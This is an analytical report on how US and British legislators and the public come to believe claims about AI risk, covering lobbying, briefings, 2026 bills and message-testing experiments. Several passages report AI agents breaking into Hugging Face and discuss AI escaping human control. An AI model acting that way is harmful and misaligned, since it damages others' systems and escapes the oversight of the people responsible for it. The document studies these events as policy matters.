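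Many congressional offices now put questions to AI chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that both chambers allow members and staff to use chatbots for official work, including preparing questions for hearings and drafting amendments. Mark Alford, a Republican congressman, told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant*) that he had used Grok to learn the background for a hearing. A legislator can therefore learn about a proposed law on AI companies from a product that one of those companies sells. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the answers for bias towards the company.

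Legislators also take cues from colleagues. For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed House members about particular votes and found that they often followed colleagues who knew the subject and shared their general outlook. If that is still true, a few trained members such as Foster and Obernolte may influence many others who never read an evaluation.

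Constituents influence legislators when legislators learn their views. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a proposed tax rebate and sent a random half of state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their districts wanted. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff compared about five million public Twitter messages about AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. When the public talked more about AI, members of Congress tended to talk more about it afterwards. But when he separated the messages by theme, he found this pattern only for AI's economic side, not its ethics. This order doesn't prove that the public influenced Congress, since both may have responded to the same news at different speeds.

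#### Lobbyists and campaign money

Lobbying can affect legislation without changing anyone's beliefs. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by providing research, arguments and draft text that a small office could not produce itself. In a case that fits this account, AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback in September on a Senate bill whose text was not yet public (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

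Reliable totals for AI lobbying are hard to find, partly because American companies report their total lobbying spending and do not have to break it down by issue. IBM, for instance, spent $5.6 million in 2023 on issues that included AI, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). The following year it sent as many as 100 executives to Washington to meet lawmakers about AI legislation. IBM opposed licences for AI models and wanted companies to be liable in court for the harm they cause.

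In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to late 2025. At the department responsible for technology, 314 of 350 ministerial meetings on AI were with industry. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, so they have an interest in showing that industry has a lot of influence. They acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence.

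Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a September *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, put the industry groups' election spending in the tens of millions. These groups mostly chose one-sided races, and their spending sometimes cancelled out. A backed candidate's win in a safe seat is weak evidence of what the money achieved.

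The fear that such spending will help an opponent may still affect what members say, without changing what they believe about the risk. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the industry's money affects members of Congress, and NOTUS offers this as one reason Democrats hesitate to sound hostile to AI.

### Experiments on legislators

The largest experiment on legislators and AI, Schiff and Schiff's (2023) *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether legislators would engage with information about AI. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office randomly received a story about AI, expert information, or, in the control group, background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked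 on links to further material and who registered for and attended a webinar.

Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories increased it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well, despite the 6-point difference. These are relative increases. If 5% of the control group had engaged, the figures would mean 6.4% and 6.7% in the other groups, and most offices in every group would not have engaged. Emails focused on ethics did as well as those focused on economics. Offices in more professional legislatures responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

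A click shows interest rather than belief, and it may have come from an aide instead of the legislator. Someone can also attend a webinar and reject everything in it. To measure belief, the researchers would have had to ask legislators afterwards what they believed AI systems could do, and few would have answered.

In field experiments in a US state legislature, published in 2018 and 2019, Adam Zelizer randomly chose which legislators received briefings on particular bills. The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills. They also affected colleagues who had not been briefed, which supports Kingdon's account of how members follow one another. A briefing may therefore influence more legislators than those who receive it, though its mistakes can spread in the same way. The bills were not about AI, and cosponsoring a bill is easier than voting against one's party.

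Nathan Lee's *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), a national survey of local and state policymakers, found that members of both parties moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards expert evidence, even when it didn't suit their side. The survey showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some would be unwelcome to Republicans and others to Democrats.

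Danish politicians did less well in a 2019 study by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues, which asked 954 of them to interpret figures on politically charged questions, such as whether public or private providers do better. Many misread figures that contradicted their existing attitudes, and those who received more evidence relied on their attitudes more. The two results are compatible, because Lee told policymakers what experts had concluded, while the Danish politicians had to interpret the numbers themselves. A legislator might accept AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview and still misinterpret the success rates behind it.

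Lee's result is encouraging for communicating about AI risk, but his method requires an established finding, such as how often a model completed a test. It can't be used for the question of whether AI will escape human control, because experts disagree on the answer. No experiment described here shows how legislators respond when qualified experts contradict each other, which is their usual situation on AI.

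### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians about the risk of extinction from AI. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimated that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and most of those had used a chatbot only for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Several politicians said they usually heard from technology firms about AI's benefits.

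Her notes show which beliefs made parliamentarians harder to persuade. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others thought an AI would have to be conscious or evil before it could scheme against its developers. Some accepted the danger but thought governments could do nothing about it, since they had not managed to remove harmful videos from the internet. A general lecture on how AI works would not have corrected the first belief, which is about how companies behave.

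García Martínez found that when she said "AI poses an extinction risk", people asked why they should believe her. She had more success when she showed them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, then explained who Hinton, Bengio and the company heads were. This approach asks people to judge who is credible instead of judging AI themselves. Her account explains how to answer the suspicion that executives are exaggerating the risk to attract investment, but not how to present the disagreement among scientists, which the list of signatories leaves out.

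#### What the signatures show

About a third of the parliamentarians García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. By 5 May 2026, the campaign had 125 supporters, according to lgonza and a co-author. They calculate that about 48.5% of the politicians who had a meeting and were not already supporters signed afterwards. This rate excludes people who signed without a meeting.

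The statement reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction, asserts that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The first of these is true whatever a signatory thinks of the risk. A peer could sign because she wants regulation and thinks a hostile state might misuse superintelligence, while believing that extinction is very unlikely. The signatures are good evidence that 125 politicians were willing to put their names to a statement that mentions extinction, but they don't show how likely any of them thinks it is.

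lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it one of the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI commented on a draft of their assessment. An independent evaluator would probably have been harsher about the comparison. The campaign that lgonza and the co-author considered closest in speed, the People's Pledge for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI's 125 supporters include only about 46 MPs, which works out at 35 a year. The rest are peers, who face no voters, and members of the devolved legislatures. Several of the other campaigns also ran for many years, and a campaign usually wins its easiest supporters first, so an average over 15 or 40 years makes an older campaign look slow. On the other hand, the People's Pledge had well-connected founders and a cause that most voters already supported,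 while ControlAI started without contacts on a subject few MPs had considered.

Some supporters have done more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza and a co-author published their assessment.

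There was no control group, so nobody can tell how many of these politicians the briefings persuaded. Those who accepted an invitation may have been more worried to begin with, and all of them were also exposed to news about AI. ControlAI could find out by inviting a random half of the remaining parliamentarians now and the rest six months later, then comparing the two groups' speeches, questions and votes during those six months.

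### Congress in September 2026

In the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, members of Congress who had seldom discussed AI rules began calling for them. The Reuters report *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (CNA) found a broader reaction than after earlier warnings by AI company staff. Democrats led it, and a smaller number of Republicans joined. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the situation "scary stuff" on television. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

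Some members cited what the insiders had said. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the *Journal* that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Others cited what agents had done. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that recent hacking by groups of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm agents could do to computer systems. Ten House members from both parties wrote a letter calling on congressional leaders to pass AI legislation urgently, and Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reports that they treated the Hugging Face attack as a turning point.

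The second reason is better evidence about AI, because investigators could examine what the agents did, but most of the people who gave it had already made up their minds. Roe's January list includes Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu and Beyer among the members worried about safety, and Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill in 2025. Their letter was meant to remove other people's doubts. The break-in happened in July but the rush of proposals came in September, so the attack alone did not cause the rush. The resignation seems to have made AI more urgent for many members, and the attack gave them something concrete to cite. Cruz may be one of the few prominent members whose public position changed, although he too was already involved in drafting a bill.

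#### The bills

Most of the bills that members promoted in September were older than the warnings. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said in July that he had been working on his "for quite a while". Solender writes that the warnings revived existing proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several of them, and The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* also mentions a July House bill on audits.

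| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Federal testing programme | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control |
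| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a way to shut down powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| Senate draft | Klobuchar (Democrat), Cruz and Thune (Republicans) | Have developers test models with government experts, with a focus on biological and nuclear threats |
| House audit bill | Six members of both parties | Require security audits by independent auditors whom the Commerce Department accredits |
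| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent) | Ban superintelligence and pause AI development |

These proposals rest on different beliefs about where the danger lies. Cruz described the Senate draft as a response to biological and nuclear threats, which mostly involve people misusing AI. Coxon had warned about AI escaping human control. A senator frightened by Coxon's thread could therefore vote for a law that does little to prevent loss of control. The kill switch targets loss of control, but it only works if somebody notices the problem while the system is still running somewhere the switch can shut it down.

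### The case for waiting

The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought the warnings about extinction were overstated. He argued that Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people building the technology, that companies could choose to slow down on their own, and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Donald Trump said the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax but wanted the industry to design its own rules first, so that Congress could later write some of them into law.

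Johnson is right that few members of Congress could write a good test for dangerous hacking ability, but Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give that job to the Energy Department, much as Congress leaves the testing of medicines to specialists. Legislators would still have to decide whether to require the tests, which isn't a question technical skill can settle. Johnson's point about China is a stronger argument against a ban or a long pause than against a duty to report break-ins, which takes a company far less time. An opponent of regulation could answer that small duties tend to grow.

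Waiting for the industry also assumes that companies will report honestly on themselves. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants mandatory audits of the leading AI developers, says in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful. If she is right, the companies' own assurances will become less reliable each year. But if Congress had written rules in 2024, they might have focused on deepfakes and chatbots and left out agents. A law that names an agency and lets it update the tests would avoid part of this problem, but it would also give officials more power.

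Some opponents of regulation questioned the motives of the people calling for it. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Legislators who share this suspicion will discount later warnings too, whatever the evidence.

By 16 September, Congress had almost run out of time to act before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill and that their committee would not act before the election. The same day, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. Members had become more worried within days, but the disagreements that had held up earlier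 bills remained.

### Since the election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In *The Argument*'s poll in early summer, 6% put AI among their top two issues. These figures do not show a ninefold rise in AI's importance, because the exit poll named AI, combined it with data centres and did not make voters rank it against the cost of living. Legislators may still act on the larger figure because they have just read about it.

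Democrats disagree about how to organise Congress's work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate leader to Schumer, who has not taken a position. Some incoming House committee leaders oppose a special committee in the House because it would take AI away from their own committees. The choice affects what members will learn, since a special committee could build up expert staff, while each existing committee would see only the part of AI that falls under its subject. In the House, Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides have started a caucus of more than two dozen members that plans to assess AI incidents as they happen and inform Congress's response.

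The Associated Press reported on 4 December that members of Congress still had no consensus on the main ideas for a law, or on whether it should override state laws. It also reported that urgency had grown that week because two committees had questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Senator Elizabeth Warren said his conduct showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to pass laws. The hearings weakened the argument that the industry can police itself, though they provided no new information about what AI systems can do.

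Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. Trump can also veto any bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk next year. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March framework, but the framework's main points, such as protecting children and limiting electricity costs, do not address loss of control.

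Lori Trahan already faces this choice with the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require more incident reporting, and audits when companies use AI to build AI. These changes address objections to the original from Democrats and safety advocates. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to them, and she may go ahead without him.

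## Which messages change what the public believes?

Public pressure could help decide whether Congress passes an AI law, so campaigners want to know how to create it. Some warn about human extinction, others about job losses or harm to children. Academics and advocates have tested these messages on the public, and most found that a short text can change people's answers, usually by a small amount. But the tests vary in quality, and few measured the same thing.

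### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American*. These critics think predictions of extinction distract from current harms, such as biased decisions and fake sexual images, and that this suits technology companies.

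Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make readers care less about present harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024, two with 3,000 people each and one with 4,800. Most participants were American and the rest were British. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses, recording them before collecting any data. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

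Reading the existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their average rating was 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. That is about the same change as if one reader in four had moved up a point. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

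| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

If the warnings distracted people, these figures should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the rise of 0.18 was the only clear change. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

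*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this study as showing that the distraction claim is simply untrue. The study is evidence against the idea that one worry crowds out another in readers' minds. But governments, newspapers and research funders have limited time and money. A minister who spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on biased hiring software, whatever voters believe, and an experiment on readers cannot measure that tradeoff. Gilardi drew a more modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

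### Fear and hope

The tone of a warning may matter as well as its subject. Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

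The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of the hopeful article showed the highest average support, but the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance. An automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless reports that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it, which may explain why the hopeful article did at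 least as well as the frightening one. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, because Johanna did not randomly assign people's confidence in regulation.

She used only one article for each tone, so the results may reflect other differences between the texts. For example, readers found the fearful article less credible. She also cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing among statistical methods. The comparison with the control group is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the tones.

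### Arguments and counterarguments

People who read an argument that AI is dangerous don't always become more worried. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially powerless. They then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate.

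In the largest poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 points. In the polls that listed counterarguments under each argument, 7 people raised their estimate, 21 lowered it and 12 left it unchanged. The counterarguments probably caused the difference, but AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see them.

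One of the eleven arguments was a decoy claiming that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It had nothing to do with extinction, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. Only two of the other arguments did worse at raising participants' estimates of the risk. So when people call a message compelling, they may mean that it is well written or that they agree with it, and it may not have changed their minds about the danger.

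Of the eleven arguments, the one that experts are worried did worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk. A plausible explanation, suggested by a reader of the results, is that the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who moved from 11% to 5% may have understood the argument better than someone who moved up, since 5% was also the median answer in AI Impacts' own survey of researchers, but a campaigner would count that change as a failure. The ranking of the arguments is unreliable because only about 45 people saw each one.

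Participants who chose a range by clicking a button gave substantially lower probabilities than those who used a slider or typed a number, possibly because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

### Asking the same people before and after

Studies without a control group show larger shifts. In ten surveys from 2023, 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about AI causing human extinction. Their average estimate of the probability that this happens within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The researchers also reported that 40% of participants became more aware of the danger, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. But the researchers counted people who ranked AI lower as showing no effect, so this method would record an increase in awareness even if people just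 gave slightly different answers the second time.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before taking questions. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

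The mean estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median jumped when the middle answer moved from one range to the next. People were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so their estimates don't show what they thought would actually happen.

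Newcomers changed their views the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour with one speaker. Researchers disagree on the question, so this added confidence is not clearly an improvement.

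The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt they ought to agree with it afterwards. Soares also helped to evaluate his own talk. The result shows that interested people can become more worried in an evening, but it doesn't show how people new to the subject would react or how much of the change came from his arguments.

### The case against leading with extinction

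Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think they should talk to the public about other subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have produced years of headlines but no mass movement. They recommend talking about jobs, children and relationships instead. They believe voters would then care more about AI and demand rules that also reduce the larger risks.

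They offer psychological reasons for the failure. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unrelated to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but few people have experienced anything like an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

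A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 compared 18 messages, three each about children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs won most often, followed closely by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

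A ranking like this doesn't show whether any message works. A respondent who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages on her screen must still call one the least compelling, so a message that would have persuaded her scores badly. The winning message may also be just the best of four that wouldn't get her to act. The method also relies on people's own judgement of what would move them, and AI Impacts' music argument shows how misleading that can be. On the other hand, Trippenbach and colleagues had little reason to want this result, since they take extinction seriously and say that warnings about it moved them personally.

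#### A British trial

A randomised trial from March 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports the results. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Since the top score is exactly 100, the scores are probably relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

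By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, but the overall total doesn't show which harm persuaded them. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, whereas in Johanna's experiment, fear was correlated with support for a pause. Fear may be enough to make people approve of a policy, while anger may move them to act, but neither study randomly assigned emotions.

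Jobs ranked first in the American ranking but well behind the environment in the British trial, so campaigners cannot assume that the best theme in one country will work in the other. Social Change Lab wanted to run its experiments in both countries, according to its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The essay says no representative trial has yet tested what moves Americans to act.

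The essay also compares a London march against AI extinction risk, which about 300 people joined in February 2026, with a small town's petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition is much easier than joining a march, and a town can stop a data centre more easily than 300 marchers can stop AI development.

Campaigns about jobs and children may not lead to rules against loss of control, even if those themes are the best for mobilising people. The essay argues that they could, but describes this as its least proven claim. Its reasons are that a campaign about one child's death in Britain grew into a broad law on online safety, and that testing and incident reporting can serve several purposes. Voters angry about lost jobs might instead ask for retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop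 an AI agent from breaking into a computer.

#### Personal stories about distant risks

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making a distant danger feel personal persuades more people. One experiment covered cuts to science funding, with 1,007 participants, and another covered cyberattacks on satellites, with 894. In each, a random third of participants wrote a story about the danger disrupting their own lives, using an AI system that suggested details based on facts they had given about themselves. Another third read an expert's story on the same topic, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated.

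Writing the personal story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. An effect of this size would mean that the average writer felt the danger was closer than about 64% of readers did. The effect on policy attitudes was less consistent, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. The smaller effect may be partly due to the questions used to measure attitudes, which the researchers changed between the experiments.

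These results support part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, since people can be led to feel that a danger concerns them. They also suggest that the danger doesn't have to be familiar already. A campaigner could write about a hospital that loses its records to a runaway AI agent instead of switching to jobs. It is unclear whether that would work for AI, and an invented story could mislead readers about what AI agents have done so far.

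### Does thinking of death make people look away?

Trippenbach and colleagues' claim about death comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death cause deep anxiety, which people protect themselves from by pushing the thought away or defending the beliefs that give their lives meaning. A slogan such as "everyone dies" would therefore attract attention at first, but most people would then dismiss it.

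The evidence for the theory is disputed. In one of its classic experiments, American students who had written about their own death became more hostile to an author who criticised the United States. In 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants, had tried and failed to reproduce this result. Supporters of the theory objected to their analysis.

The tests of messages about AI don't fit the theory well either. Readers' risk ratings rose after warnings of extinction in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and in Johanna's, which should not have happened if readers dismissed the warnings. Johanna's readers also became slightly more willing to look for information about the danger, although the theory suggests they would avoid it. And Trippenbach and colleagues consider stories about the deaths of teenagers the most powerful. These stories are threatening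 to parents, who imagine losing a child, though Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that a stranger's death is less threatening than one's own.

However, people at home can scroll past a warning that participants in an experiment are paid to read to the end, so avoidance might reduce a warning's audience without weakening its effect on those who read it. A researcher could test this by offering people several headlines, some mentioning death, and recording which articles they open. The ranking survey could not show whether avoidance was the cause, because a message about extinction can also rank low for being implausible, remote or hard to act on.

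### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face story

Describing something similar that has already happened can make a future danger plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script.

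The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They treated future dangers as plausible, while the earlier groups had seen them as conjecture. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures.

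This result is plausible because few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, and listeners who suspect the executives' motives can still be alarmed by what the agents did. In the British parliament, García Martínez had more success with the names of scientists and company heads, but politicians may be more impressed by prominent signatories than conservative voters are.

The groups can't show that the Hugging Face story caused the change, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. Participants then mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. More news about AI had also appeared between the rounds. Both scripts began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, so nobody knows how the story would have worked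 on its own.

The event may not have to be real. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested stories about AI with identifiable victims. Most came from news reports, but the most compelling was an invented one about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. People may have responded to the Hugging Face story because it was concrete, and not only because it was true. If so, a false story could persuade as well as an accurate one, and campaigners could be tempted to use fiction.

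#### Why focus groups cannot settle the question

Focus groups are useful for learning how people talk about a subject and which sentences confuse them. Participants in the July groups, for instance, used AI and didn't feel any dumber, so they rejected the claim that it makes people dumber. A survey would have revealed this only if its designer had thought to ask about it. But a focus group is usually small, and its participants hear one another's opinions, so one confident speaker can sway the whole group.

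The organiser's aims also matter. Engagious names no sponsor, but it presents its main result as "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". It also tested an optimistic script about AI and found its arguments weak. A fair test would let people who believe in AI's benefits write that script. *Effective AI Outreach*, whose author considers public outreach the most urgent cause in AI safety, reports that short explanations raised concern and support for regulation in a 100-person pilot study. Advocates can do honest research, but they choose which messages to test and when to stop revising, and they are less likely to publish a test in which nothing worked.

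A randomised experiment could distinguish between the explanations at little cost. One group would read the executives' warnings, another the Hugging Face story, a third both and a fourth neither, with every other sentence the same. If researchers recruited enough conservatives and liberals, they could also check whether their responses differ.

### Worry, action and accuracy

Two campaigners can each cite a successful message and mean different things by success.

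| Outcome | An example of the question | Tests that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived danger | How capable is AI of causing a catastrophe? | Hoes and Gilardi; Johanna |
| Estimated probability | What is the chance of extinction? | AI Impacts; Kestin and Soares; Johanna |
| Policy support | Should a federal agency regulate AI? | Johanna; Engagious |
| Willingness to act | Which message would make you contact a representative? | Trippenbach and colleagues; Social Change Lab |

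A message that succeeds on one outcome may fail on another. Participants in Engagious' July groups supported all six policies they heard about, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so advocates of those policies may not need to frighten anyone. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment on AI's economic effects, political arguments won agreement but reduced petition signatures. Warnings about existential risk raised perceived danger in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but the subject came last in a ranking of what moves people to act. The advice to avoid the subject is therefore compatible with those experimental results.

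None of these results shows whether people's beliefs about AI became more accurate. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about false statements, but the statements weren't about AI. Hou and colleagues, who tested human-like wording, came closer by asking nine comprehension questions about their articles, but they used the answers only to exclude the 85 of 900 responses with fewer than seven correct.

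Since experts disagree about the risk of extinction, researchers would have to ask listeners about the evidence in the message instead. After the Hugging Face story, they could ask whether the agents were in a test, whether anybody had told them to attack that company, and whether they remained out of control. A listener who answers that the agents are still out of control on the internet has been persuaded by a false belief, although her dial may have shown the reaction the campaigners wanted.

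### How long do the effects last?

Most of these researchers questioned people within minutes of giving them a message, so the effects may have faded soon afterwards. In experiments on other subjects, published in 2018, Alexander Coppock and colleagues found that newspaper opinion articles changed readers' views and that roughly half of the effect remained ten days later. If the effects of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines fade at the same rate, a rise of 0.25 points would shrink to about 0.12 within ten days. It could shrink further, since a headline gives people less to remember than an article.

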